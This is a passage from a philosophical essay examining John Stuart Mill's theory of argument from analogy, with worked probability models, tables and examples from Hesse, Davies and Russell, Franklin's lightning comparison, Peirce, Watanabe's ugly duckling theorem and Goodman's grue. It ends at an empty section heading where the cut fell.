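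A shared hindrance can count in favour of *m*. In a later experiment, reported in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, Lee and Holyoak (2010) told 45 students about an invented liver disease that rats get in two forms. In both forms, a hormone and an enzyme each tend to cause the disease, but an antibody blocks the enzyme in one form and the hormone in the other. The students then judged how likely it was that various human patients had each form.

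When the description of a patient named the particular hormone and enzyme, the students could tell which form of the disease was relevant, and the antibody should have made that form seem less likely. When the description mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", they could tell the forms apart only by what the antibody was responding to. Lee and Holyoak predicted that the antibody would then make the form it was responding to seem *more* likely, even though it tends to prevent the disease. The results closely matched their predictions. This fits Mill's view that one resemblance is a sign of others, because the antibody is also evidence that the patient's condition is of the same kind as the rats'.

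### Hesse's condition

Mary Hesse, who required a causal relation in the source case, also treated differences more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under her no-essential-difference condition an argument from analogy is unacceptable if inquirers have shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. She doesn't define "essential" but suggests it means closely and causally connected with the known resemblances. Her example is the comparison between heat and a flowing fluid, which greatly influenced the theory of how heat travels. A fluid is conserved, meaning that its total quantity stays the same as it flows. Hesse thinks the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

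Hesse, like Mill, would reject the argument for life on the moon. In her view, an argument that fails the condition gives its conclusion no support, and she has no theory of degrees of support for arguments that pass. For Mill, every difference weakens the argument unless we know it to be irrelevant, and when a necessary condition is missing, the remaining resemblances become evidence against the conclusion. Hesse's version is safer here because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that all these resemblances count against the conclusion. But it is too strict if *m* can arise in another way. For example, a house without a boiler may still be warm, even if the house next door needs its boiler to be warm.

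The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Hesse for applying her condition to the comparison as a whole, regardless of what is being inferred from it. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. A mathematician might guess by analogy that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is a good one, even though rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that seem essential, since one is flat and the other solid. Heat and fluid flow obey laws of the same mathematical form, so a conclusion that depends only on that form might still hold despite the discovery about conservation.

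English courts have faced this problem in deciding how far a precedent extends. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer made ill by a dead snail in it. The maker had a duty to take reasonable care, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to a firm of engineers whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a faulty crane, because he could have examined the crane and knew about its defects. A lift has very little in common with a bottle of ginger beer, but only the crane case differed in a way that mattered to this duty.

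Mill avoids this criticism because, for him, which differences matter depends on the property being inferred. In the moon example, the absence of air and water matters because animals need them, but it would hardly matter if we wanted to know whether the moon has mountains. Bartha's test works the same way, since an analogy fails it only if the target lacks something that helps to explain or produce *m* in the source.

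### Competing analogies

So far there has been only one source case, but Mill adds that the target may resemble some things that have *m* and others that we know lack it. Amber shares some properties with vegetable products and others with minerals. An unsigned painting may resemble one master's work in some ways and another's just as strongly in others. A vase may look partly Greek and partly Etruscan or Egyptian. Mill assumes that none of these has a feature that would settle the matter by itself, such as a technique that only one workshop used.

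Mill describes this competition but gives no rule for deciding it. If we applied his general rule to each source and chose the one with the best balance of resemblances over differences, we would count many resemblances that don't help us choose. For example, if both painters worked in oil on canvas, an unsigned picture in the same medium is more like the work of each, but this doesn't tell us which of them painted it. We need features that are common in one painter's work and rare in the other's.

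The question may also be badly posed. Amber is tree resin that has fossilised in the ground, so it resembles both vegetable products and minerals. Sticky resin on bark is the better comparison for explaining how an insect got inside it, while a stone is better for predicting whether it will rot on a shelf. The painting may be by someone neither comparison suggests, such as a pupil who had studied with both masters.

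Mill had a better method. Two chapters earlier, he sets out a theorem for judging which of several possible causes produced an event. For each cause, we multiply the probability that it was present, judged before considering the event, by the probability that it would have produced the event. A cause is more likely to be the right one the larger this product is.

Suppose we would otherwise think the vase equally likely to be Greek or Etruscan. Its handles are of a type found on eight in ten Greek vases and two in ten Etruscan ones, which favours a Greek origin by four to one. Its painted figures are in a style found on three in ten Greek vases and six in ten Etruscan ones, which favours an Etruscan origin by two to one. If the handles and the figures vary independently within each tradition, together they favour a Greek origin by two to one. If all Greek and Etruscan vases are made of clay,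 the fact that this one is clay favours neither origin.

Mill doesn't use the theorem in his chapter on analogy, perhaps because it requires figures like these. To get them, someone would have to examine many vases and record how often each feature occurs, which in Mill's terms is induction.

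## Nine properties in ten: the probability, and the discount for what is unknown

Mill gives just one figure for the strength of an analogy. If we observe B at length and find that it shares nine in ten of its known properties with A, he holds that there is "a probability of nine to one" that B also has any particular derivative property of A. These odds are equivalent to a probability of 0.9. By the same reasoning, six shared properties in ten would give odds of six to four, or a probability of 0.6, and five would give an even chance.

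Mill gets this figure by supposing that the properties we haven't observed agree and differ in about the same proportion as those we have. Suppose a botanist compares an unfamiliar plant with a well-known one on 20 points and finds that 18 match. If she examines 50 more, Mill would have her expect about 45 to match. She can't tell beforehand which ones won't, so she gives each of the 50 a 0.9 probability of matching.

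Her reasoning depends on two assumptions that Mill doesn't state. The 20 points must be a fair sample of all the plant's properties, and the property she wants to infer must be at least as likely to match as the rest.

### Drawing properties from an urn

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Roy Harrod put the sampling argument into explicit mathematical form in 1956. Learning whether the target shares ten of the source's properties is like drawing ten balls at random from an urn. The urn holds one ball for each property of the source, white if the target shares it and black if it doesn't. If nine of the ten are white, most of the balls still in the urn are probably white, because we would seldom draw so many white balls from an urn of mostly black ones.

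Even a fair draw of ten balls leaves a good deal of doubt about the proportion in the urn. We would draw nine or more white balls about 15 per cent of the time if only 70 per cent of the balls in a very large urn were white, and about 5 per cent of the time if 60 per cent were. Finding that two things agree in nine of ten properties is therefore good evidence that they agree in most respects, but weaker evidence that they agree in as many as 90 per cent of them.

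The encyclopedia's objection is that nobody draws properties from an urn. Someone who argues for an analogy will pick out similarities, and a critic will pick out differences. An honest inquirer's sample can also be lopsided, because some properties are much easier to observe than others. Our botanist would see the colour of the petals long before she learned anything about the chemistry of the sap. If she relied on a published description of the plant, it might contain too many differences, since botanists describe a new species partly by recording what distinguishes it from its relatives. (This is all on the assumption that a list of ten properties means something in the first place, which is open to doubt.)

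The other assumption is a problem even if the sample is fair. The figure of 0.9 is an average over all the properties of the source, and some of them are much safer to infer than others. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, describe two cars, John's and Bob's, of the same make, model, engine and year. If John's is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, we can't conclude that Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so no measure of their overall similarity can explain why the first inference is good and the second bad.

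The same problem arises with derivative properties, so it wouldn't help Mill to reply that he was talking only about those, and that a coat of paint doesn't follow from anything basic about the car. Suppose one oyster in a thousand from a bay contains a pearl. We open one and find a pearl, then pick out another that matches it in nine of the ten respects we can check from outside, such as size, shape and shell texture. Whether an oyster has a pearl presumably depends on other facts about the oyster, so having a pearl is derivative in Mill's sense. Yet it would be foolish to bet on a second pearl at nine to one, because most of what the two oysters share is common to nearly all oysters, while pearls are rare. Mill's figure doesn't depend on how rare the inferred property, *m*, is.

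### If the conclusion depends on a few of the properties

Mill's own account of analogy suggests a different calculation. He supposes that *m* depends on some property of the source, but that we don't know which. We could therefore ask how likely the target is to have everything *m* depends on.

Suppose we have compared *n* properties, the target shares *s* of them, and *m* depends on *r* of the *n*. If we have no idea which *r* they are, we can treat every set of *r* properties as equally likely. The chance that the target shares all *r* properties is then C(*s*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*.

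For example, suppose we have compared two vineyards in ten respects, and they differ only in the age of their vines. Suppose also that good wine depends on two of the ten. There are 45 possible pairs, and nine of them include the age of the vines. The vineyards match on both respects in each of the other 36, so the chance that the second vineyard has what good wine depends on is 36/45, or 0.8. The table gives the chance for other cases.

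| Number of properties *m* depends on | Target shares nine of ten | Target shares six of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Mill's figures hold if *m* depends on a single property. If it depends on more, the chance is lower, and much lower when there are several differences. A target that shares nine properties has one and a half times the chance of a target that shares six if *m* depends on one property, but more than four times the chance if *m* depends on three. A given amount of similarity therefore supports a conclusion about something simple, such as whether a powder will dissolve, better than one about something that needs many conditions at once, such as whether a transplanted tree will bear fruit.

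We should count only relevant properties in *r*. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, points out that a set of facts can determine the answer to a question even if some of them are superfluous. An American's zip code and the niceness of her neighbours determine which state she lives in, but the zip code is enough by itself. Davies calls a property relevant only if some set of facts that determines the answer would no longer do so without that property. If we counted the neighbours as well as the zip code, *r* would be 2 instead of 1, and with nine of ten properties shared, the probability would be 0.8 instead of 0.9.

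The model also leaves out the possibility that the target has *m* in some other way. A house without a boiler may have a stove. To allow for this, let *c* be the chance that the target shares all the relevant properties, and let *q* be the chance that it has *m* if it doesn't share them all. The chance that it has *m* is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

The value of *q* can make a large difference. Suppose Anna is right-handed, a stranger resembles her in six respects out of ten, and her right-handedness depends on three of the ten. The chance that the stranger shares all three is 0.17. But about nine in ten people are right-handed whether or not they resemble Anna, so *q* is 0.9 and the stranger's chance of being right-handed is about 0.92. For a trait with a *q* of 0.2, the same resemblance would give a chance of 0.33. Mill's count gives 0.6 in both cases.

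### Knowing which properties matter

Davies and Russell show how much changes when we know which properties *m* depends on. They describe a computer program that has to find out what language Jack speaks. According to its records, Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and five feet ten, and she speaks English.

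Jack shares two of these three properties with Giuseppe and only one with Jill. By Mill's count, the chance that he speaks Italian is two in three. The relevant-properties model gives the same probability if language depends on one of the three properties and we don't know which. But the programmers have supplied a rule that nationality determines native language, with an exception for the Swiss. The program therefore skips Giuseppe, though he is more like Jack, and infers from Jill, who shares Jack's nationality, that Jack speaks English.

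Davies and Russell call this a determination rule. It doesn't specify which language goes with which nationality, so the program still needs Jill as a source. If the programmers had supplied the rule that British people speak English, the program could have answered the question without Jill or any analogy.

The figure of two in three was reasonable for someone who knew nothing about languages. Once we learn that nationality is the relevant property, the chance that Jack shares Giuseppe's language falls to zero, and the chance that he shares Jill's rises to one. So the fractions in the table are a guide to how confident we should be when we don't know which properties matter, and we should replace them as soon as we can.

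Davies and Russell accept that similarity can be a useful guide when we lack precise knowledge of relevance. Russell worked out a statistical theory of such cases, in which the probability that an analogy is correct depends on how similar the two things are. He assumed that the descriptions of the source and target include some relevant features. The relevant-properties model makes a similar assumption, and it fails if we have left those features out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Russell's 1988 version among the refinements of the sampling argument, and concludes that none of them solves the problems of counting properties and of biased samples.

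Our knowledge usually lies between a strict rule and nothing at all. For these cases, Davies proposes a measure he calls uniformity. Suppose we land on a desert island and see a green bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble". Davies suggests that we judge how confident to be that the next shreeble will be green by considering how often birds of the same species have matched in colour in our past experience.

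Davies recommends averaging over species rather than over pairs of birds. Suppose we know ten species. In nine of them, two birds of the same species match in colour 95 per cent of the time. In the tenth, the variabird, they match only 20 per cent of the time, and nearly all the birds we have seen were variabirds. If we picked pairs of the same species at random from our experience, almost every pair would be variabirds, and the average would be close to 20 per cent. Averaging over species gives about 88 per cent. Davies prefers this method because the shreeble is a new species and we have no reason to think it resembles the variabird more than any other. He would also give more weight to species of which we have seen a good sample.

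This seems to be a better source for Mill's figure than the proportion of matching properties. We would ask how reliably sharing a species has gone with sharing a colour, rather than count the likenesses between two shreebles. The answer could differ for beak length, or for having a scratch. But we would need a record of similar cases, and for some analogies nobody has one.

### How much is still unexplored

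Mill gave only "trifling weight" to the argument for life on the planets because he discounted an analogy's strength to allow for properties still unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this discount as a point about sample size. One of the usual textbook guidelines it lists is that the more ignorant we are about two things, the weaker the analogy between them.

If the known properties are a fair sample, the precision of our estimate depends on how many we know, and hardly at all on what proportion of the total they make up. A cook can judge a large pot of soup from one spoonful as well as a small pot, provided that she has stirred it. We can check this with the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's figure typically lies from the true one. Suppose we know ten properties, of which nine agree. If there are only 20 properties in all, so that we know half of them,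 the standard error is about 0.07. If there are 10,000, so that we know one in a thousand, it rises only to about 0.095. If we knew 100 of the 10,000, and nine in ten still agreed, it would be about 0.03.

The relevant-properties model gives much the same result. If nine of the ten properties compared agree, the chance that the target shares all three relevant ones is 0.7. If 90 of 100 properties in all agree, and the three relevant ones could be any of the 100, the chance is 0.73.

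Whether the known properties are representative matters much more. Suppose we know ten properties out of 100. Nine of the ten agree, but only half of the other 90 do. Then 54 of the 100 agree, and if *m* depends on just one of the 100, the chance that the target shares *m* is 0.54. If *m* depends on two, the chance is only 0.29. From the ten known properties, we would have estimated 0.9 and 0.8, and we could not have detected the error.

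The next table compares a fair sample with an unrepresentative one. In every row, we know ten properties, of which nine agree.

| Properties in all | Standard error if the ten are a fair sample | Chance that the target shares one relevant property if only half of the rest agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

The last column partly supports Mill. If the unexplored properties agree less often than the known ones, then the more of them there are, the more the known ones overstate the resemblance. A large unexplored region is therefore a good reason for caution if we suspect that our sample is biased. Mill had reason to suspect this about the moon, since astronomers had studied it only from a distance and had seen only one side. But he doesn't mention bias, and treats the size of the unexplored region as a reason for caution in itself.

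The calculation for 100 properties also assumes that each property is equally likely to be the relevant one, but we often know that some are more likely than others. The chance of 0.54 combines a one-in-ten chance that the relevant property is among the ten we have compared, nine of which agree, with a nine-in-ten chance that it is among the other 90, half of which agree. Suppose an experienced wine-maker chose the ten points of comparison, and we are 80 per cent confident that the relevant one is among them. The chance that the second vineyard shares it then rises to 0.82, although we still know only a tenth of the properties.

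Blood transfusion is an extreme case. Suppose one patient accepts blood from a donor without any trouble, and a doctor wonders whether a second patient could safely receive blood from the same donor. If she knows that the two patients have the same blood groups, she has a good reason to think so, even if she knows almost nothing else about either of them. If she knows thousands of facts about both patients but not their blood groups, she should be very worried. (She would still test the second patient's blood against the donor's, since blood groups aren't the only thing that can go wrong.)

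We can sometimes reduce the unexplored region by listing what we haven't checked and then checking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "neutral analogy" for what we accept about the source without knowing whether it also holds of the target. For example, the owner of the second vineyard may know that the first vineyard's cellar stays at 12 degrees but not have measured her own, which she can easily do. Mill's unexplored region also includes properties that nobody has noticed in either case, such as an unknown yeast. We can't list these, so we have to judge from other evidence how likely they are to matter.

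### What ignorance should do to the probability

Mill doesn't say how to apply the discount. Suppose the known properties of two vineyards suggest a probability of 0.6 that the second will make unusually good wine, but we are unsure whether we have looked at the right ones.

Our ignorance isn't evidence that the wine will be ordinary, so it doesn't justify simply lowering the probability. Someone else might compare the second vineyard with a third, which makes ordinary wine, and conclude that the second will make ordinary wine too. He would be as ignorant as we are. If ignorance lowered the probability of every conclusion, it would make both good wine and ordinary wine less likely, which is impossible if the wine must be one or the other.

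It makes more sense to pull the probability back towards what it was before we made the comparison. Suppose one new vineyard in ten makes unusually good wine, and we are 50 per cent confident that whatever makes the wine good is among the properties we compared. If it is, the probability is 0.6. If it isn't, the comparison has told us little, and we should stay near 0.1. The average is 0.35. (If Mill is right that each resemblance is a sign of others, we should end up a little higher, because the vineyards' known resemblances make unknown ones more likely.)

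On this approach, ignorance can also raise a probability. If a stranger differs from Anna in eight respects out of ten, Mill's count gives him a 0.2 chance of being right-handed. The less confident we are that those ten respects have anything to do with handedness, the closer our estimate should be to 0.9, the figure for people in general.

This is probably the best way to understand Mill's discount. When he discusses the planets, he thinks the "considerations of resemblance" deserve little weight, but he doesn't conclude that the planets are probably uninhabited. This reading also fits his claim that a resemblance gives a conclusion some probability "beyond what would otherwise exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar standard modern definition, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was on background knowledge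 alone.

But the approach doesn't fit the nine-to-one figure, which doesn't take any earlier probability into account. Before we compared the oysters, the odds of a pearl were 1 to 999. Suppose that oysters with pearls are ten times as likely as other oysters to look so much like our first one. The odds become 10 to 999, so a pearl is about ten times as likely as before, but the chance is still only about one in a hundred. If the moon's resemblances to the earth exactly balanced the differences, five in ten would give an even chance that the moon has inhabitants. Mill held that analogy would then give no presumption either way, which should leave the earlier probability unchanged.

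The remaining option is to keep the probability the same but treat it as easier to overturn. John Maynard Keynes distinguished between a probability and the weight of the evidence behind it. Mill's count gives 0.9 whether we have found 9 agreements in 10 properties or 90 in 100. If we then examine ten more properties and none agree, 9 in 10 becomes 9 in 20, or 0.45, while 90 in 100 becomes 90 in 110, or about 0.82.

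A formula of Laplace's combines this idea with the adjustment towards an earlier probability. If we first treat every proportion of agreement as equally likely, and then find *s* agreements among *n* properties, the chance that the next one agrees is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Nine in ten gives 0.83 and 90 in 100 gives 0.89, so we get close to Mill's figure only after much observation, as he requires. The formula doesn't include the number of properties still unexamined. It also gives an even chance when we know nothing, which is a poor starting point for pearls.

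How far we should discount the figure depends on what we don't know. If we chose the properties fairly but have compared only a few, we can keep a figure near the one we found and expect to revise it. If we doubt that we have compared the right properties, we should move back towards the probability we started with, and comparing more properties of the same sort won't help. The owner of the second vineyard could find a hundred more ways in which its soil matches the first vineyard's and still learn nothing about the yeast.

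### Adjacent cases

The relevant-properties model helps explain why Mill sees considerable value only in analogies between adjacent cases, whose circumstances are very similar. Suppose an effect has always appeared alongside 20 conditions but needs only three of them. If a new case lacks one of the 20, the chance that it has all three is 0.85. If it lacks two, the chance is 0.72, and if it lacks ten, only 0.11.

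This calculation covers only the conditions on the list. A better reason to trust adjacent cases is that they are likely to share unexplored properties too. Suppose two loaves are made from the same dough and baked side by side, and the one we taste is delicious. We know little about the chemistry of either loaf, so the unexplored region is enormous. But nearly everything in it is the same for both, so we can be confident that the other is delicious too.

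Mill had reasoned similarly about adjacency in time. He imagines a bedridden man who lives within earshot of Niagara and has never seen the falls. The man might think that the sound would last for ever. If he knew that it came from water pouring over a barrier of rock and wearing it away, he would know that the sound must one day stop. Even without knowing this, he can be confident about tomorrow, because whatever causes the sound has lasted a long time and will probably last another day. The further ahead he looks, the more chances there are for something to interfere. Likewise, each additional difference in circumstances between two cases is another chance for an unnoticed condition to have changed.

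The man near Niagara can tell that tomorrow is close to today without knowing what causes the sound. But we judge that two cases are close in circumstances from the resemblances we have found, so their closeness can't be an independent reason to trust those resemblances. We need some other reason to think that the rest of their properties agree. With the loaves, the reason is that they came from the same dough.

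Mill's example of an unfamiliar animal or plant is a favourable case for the same reason. If a new beetle looks very much like a known one, they probably share a fairly recent ancestor, and so much internal anatomy that nobody has examined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mill saw no difficulty in such inferences about new species, given how much people already knew about zoology and botany. An entomologist who has dissected hundreds of beetles knows how often those with similar wing cases also have similar guts. If we find nine resemblances in ten between two things of a wholly new kind, we have no such experience from which to judge what the tenth property, or the hundredth, is likely to be.

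## Whether properties can be counted

When Mill gives odds of nine to one for an analogy, he assumes that we can count the properties two things share. Two botanists who carefully count the plants with blue flowers in a bed will get the same number. But if they each listed the properties of a single plant, their lists would almost certainly differ in length, and it's hard to see what would make either length correct.

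Counting the properties on a list can go wrong in three ways. We can divide one property into several, or merge several into one. Some properties may depend on others, so that we count one resemblance twice. Whoever draws up the list also chooses which properties to include.

Benjamin Franklin's comparison of lightning with the "electrical fluid", which experimenters of his day produced by rubbing glass, has all three problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1749 list of twelve agreements. Both lightning and the fluid give light, of the same colour, and both move swiftly and in a crooked line. Metals conduct both. Both explode with a crack, can exist in water or ice, and smell of sulphur. Both tear apart the bodies they pass through, kill animals, melt metals and set fire to flammable substances. Franklin knew that points attract the electrical fluid, and he thought they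 would probably attract lightning too, since the two "agree in all the particulars wherein we can already compare them".

### Division

Franklin's list could have been longer. In a letter that the National Humanities Center reproduces, he reports melting small quantities of copper, silver and gold with electrical strokes. If lightning also melts all three, we could count three agreements where he counted one. We could also count conduction by metals as six agreements, by listing iron, copper, silver, gold, lead and tin separately, and setting fire to things as two, by separating spirits from gunpowder, which would bring the total to 20.

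The list could also have been much shorter. A modern physicist might count a spark's light, colour, speed, crooked path, noise and smell as one agreement, because they are all parts of a single event, a current breaking suddenly through air. She might count conduction by metals and subsisting in water as a second agreement, about what electricity can pass through, and the four kinds of damage as a third, because in each case the current releases a great deal of energy in whatever it strikes.

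Franklin listed no differences between lightning and electricity, but suppose a critic finds three. Lightning can be miles long, comes from a cloud, and is followed by thunder. The proportion of shared properties then depends on who counts them.

| Description of the agreements | Agreements | Differences | Proportion that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's own list | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Metals and fuels listed one by one | 20 | 3 | 0.87 |
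| Grouped by a modern physicist | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

By Mill's rule, the odds that points attract lightning can rise from four to one to nearly seven to one, or fall to even, depending on how the resemblances are counted, although nobody has learned anything new about lightning. A critic can also change the odds by listing length, brightness, loudness and deadliness as separate differences instead of noting once that lightning is bigger.

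A change of description can also turn a resemblance into a difference. Lightning and the spark both move swiftly, but if we measured their speeds, we would probably get two different numbers. The chapter *Two Basic Senses of Resemblance* explains why counting handles such cases badly. Orange is more like red than like blue because fewer hues lie between orange and red, not because the two have more qualities in common. Many properties that matter in science, such as temperature and mass, also come in degrees, and to count them we have to decide how close two values must be to qualify as a resemblance.

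### Dependence

Suppose that lightning isn't the electrical fluid but something else. We might still give it a 30 per cent chance of melting metals and a 30 per cent chance of smelling of sulphur. If these two effects are unrelated, the chance that it does both is only 9 per cent, so finding both would be a fairly striking coincidence, and is a good reason to think that lightning is electrical. But something that melts metals will very likely set fire to things too. If we put the chance of that at 90 per cent, the chance that it melts metals and starts fires is 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the chance that it melts metals. Once we know about the melting, the fires therefore add very little to the argument.

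So we should count only properties that are independent of one another, or at least count a dependent property for less. This requires knowing which properties depend on which, and Franklin's views show how easily we can get this wrong. We would say that lightning melts metals and starts fires because it is hot. Franklin felt no heat when he melted his copper, silver and gold, and he suspected that lightning melted metals by a "cold fusion". He therefore had a reason to count melting metals and starting fires separately, since they seemed less related to him than they really are.

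Mill distinguishes ultimate from derivative properties, but we usually can't solve this problem by counting only the ultimate ones, because we tend to argue by analogy when we don't know what they are. In 1749 nobody could have said which of the twelve properties were ultimate, and in fact none of them are.

### Selection

The previous section asked whether the known properties are a fair sample of a larger collection, but it isn't clear that there is a definite collection to sample from. Neither a bolt of lightning nor a spark lasts for an hour, or two hours, or three. We could keep adding such agreements forever, and a critic could keep adding differences, so any list is finite only because its author stopped adding to it.

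In an 1878 essay, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out that we can't simply count characters, his word for properties, as we count objects. He added that characters fall into categories, and that we usually examine one or two categories and take no sample of the rest. This is true of Franklin's list, where nearly everything is something people could see, hear or smell in a storm, or infer from the damage afterwards. The list leaves out the oldest known effect of electricity, which is that rubbed amber or glass attracts threads and bits of straw.

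Franklin's theory may also have influenced his selection. In his letter to John Mitchel dated April 29, 1749, he had proposed, as part of an explanation of thunderstorms, that electrical fire is strongly attracted to water and that the two can subsist together, so it isn't surprising that subsisting in water was among the twelve. He also wrote that lightning and the fluid agreed in *all* the particulars he could compare, so he must have decided that their enormous difference in size did not count as a particular.

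Peirce gave a good example of what happens when we choose properties after looking at the things we are comparing. In "A Theory of Probable Inference" (1883), he took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. If we subtract the smaller digit of each age from the larger and divide by three, the remainder is always one. Nobody would expect this to hold for the sixth poet. Peirce had searched for something the five ages had in common, and anyone who searches long enough will find something. He concluded that we should choose the property before we examine the sample.

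### Why Franklin's argument was good

If Franklin had only Mill's odds to offer, we could not tell how seriously to take him. Yet he was right that the experiment was worth doing. In 1752 experimenters in France followed his proposal and drew sparks from a tall pointed rod during a thunderstorm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the strength of the argument to a strong correlation between the twelve properties and attraction by points, even though nobody knew of a causal connection. This can't be quite right. People had seen all thirteen properties together only in laboratory electricity, so the properties were correlated in only one sort of thing.

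A better explanation is that the twelve agreements are evidence that lightning and the electrical fluid are the same thing. If they are, lightning should be attracted by points because the fluid is. The argument that they are the same doesn't depend much on how we count the agreements. Even after the physicist has reduced the twelve to three, it would be odd if some other substance looked, sounded and smelled like electricity in air, passed through the same materials and did the same kinds of damage. The critic's differences are also mostly what we would expect if lightning were electricity on a much larger scale.

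This is quite close to Mill's idea that shared derivative properties suggest a shared ultimate one. But we judge how strongly they suggest it by asking how surprising the agreements would be if there were no shared ultimate property. If two things both smell of sulphur, that is stronger evidence than if both give light, because many different things give light but few smell of sulphur.

### The ugly duckling theorem

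In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we count every property, any two things are as alike as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, since it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. So we can't solve the problem of selecting properties by including them all.

If a world contained only a bolt of lightning, a laboratory spark and a turnip, there would be eight possible answers to the question of which of them have a given property.

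| Things that have the property | Example |
|---|---|
| None | being a unicorn |
| Lightning only | coming out of a cloud |
| Spark only | coming from rubbed glass |
| Turnip only | being good in a stew |
| Lightning and spark | making a crack |
| Lightning and turnip | occurring outside laboratories |
| Spark and turnip | fitting on a kitchen table |
| All three | existing on earth |

Two of these eight classes contain both lightning and the spark (the class of just those two and the class of all three). Two contain neither (the empty class and the class of the turnip alone). The other four contain one but not the other. The counts are the same for lightning and the turnip, and for the spark and the turnip.

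The proof works for any number of things. For any two of them, each class made up of the others gives four different classes, depending on whether we add both things, neither, only the first or only the second. So exactly a quarter of all possible classes contain both things, a quarter contain neither, and half contain only one. With *n* things there are 2ⁿ classes, and any two things are both in 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

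If we count a resemblance only when both things have a property, each pair agrees in two of the six properties that at least one of them has. If we also count properties that both lack, each pair agrees in four out of eight. Either way, Mill's rule gives every analogy the same strength.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson gives a version of the proof that uses possible descriptions instead of classes. A die can land in six ways, so there are 2⁶, or 64, different descriptions of which number came up. Two and four share 16 of these descriptions, and so do two and five. Two and four are both even, but two and five also share a description that four lacks, namely "either two or five".

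The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the argument famous among philosophers. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he wrote that "any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two". He left out the empty class, so he counted seven classes for three things instead of eight, but any two of the things still belong together to two classes. Goodman also gave the example of luggage at an airport, where a bystander notices the bags' shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

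### Choosing the vocabulary

An obvious reply is that nobody counts properties like "being either two or five". Mill instead counted properties that observers had noticed and had words for, such as being solid or having an atmosphere. Such lists can give different results, but the theorem shows that this happens only because they leave most descriptions out.

Leaving out the complicated descriptions is not enough, because which ones are complicated depends on the words we start with. Suppose we describe things by whether they are bright and whether they are loud. Lightning is both, a lighthouse is bright and silent, and a stone is neither. Lightning agrees with the lighthouse on one point and with the stone on none.

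A language could have no word for "bright" but have the word "matched", which applies to anything that is either both bright and loud or neither. Its speakers would describe things by whether they are loud and whether they are matched.

| | Bright | Loud | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | yes | yes | yes |
| Lighthouse | yes | no | no |
| Stone | no | no | yes |

In their vocabulary, lightning shares one property with the stone, since both are matched, and none with the lighthouse. Their list is as long as ours and contains the same information, but it reverses the result.

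Whether "matched" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. We define it using "bright" and "loud", but people who start with "matched" and "loud" would have to define "bright" as "both loud and matched, or neither". Goodman used a similar definition in his "new riddle of induction". He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet we expect the rest to be green. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the grue emeralds and his own ugly duckling. In both cases, logic alone doesn't determine which descriptions we should use.

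### Mill's Kinds

Mill answers this in Book I of the *System*, long before he discusses analogy. In a chapter on classification, he points out that white things have nothing in common except their whiteness and whatever follows from it. But the members of some classes, such as sulphur, phosphorus, plants or animals, share so many properties that generations of study haven't exhausted them. He calls these classes Kinds. The common properties of a Kind don't all follow from one another, so when we discover a new one, we learn something that we couldn't have deduced from the rest.

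If Mill is right, being made of sulphur is a far more important resemblance than being yellow. A yellow lump and a yellow scarf may have little else in common, but two lumps of sulphur will melt at the same temperature, burn with the same blue flame and agree in many ways that nobody has yet tested. A class of one lump of sulphur and one turnip isn't a Kind, because its members share only what we put into the definition or what nearly everything has.

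This explains why some resemblances are such good signs of others, but it doesn't help Mill count properties. If the members of a Kind share inexhaustibly many properties, and two Kinds differ in inexhaustibly many, we can't say that two things agree in nine-tenths of their properties. Nine-tenths of an endless list has no definite meaning until someone specifies the order of the list.

The doctrine also changes how we use resemblances. If we know that two samples are both sulphur, we can infer the melting point of one from the other by ordinary induction, without listing their resemblances. If we don't know, we can use the resemblances to judge whether both are sulphur, and one distinctive property, such as the blue flame, may be better evidence than a dozen common ones. Franklin's argument works the same way if electricity is a Kind. The count is therefore only a rough guide to whether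 two things belong to the same Kind, and Mill's rule becomes a preliminary to an induction.

Many analogies compare things we already know to be of different Kinds. A doctor who infers from rats to people knows that they belong to different species. She can still point out that both are mammals, and on Mill's account animals are a Kind as well. But then she needs to know which properties mammals share and which vary from species to species.

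### Natural properties

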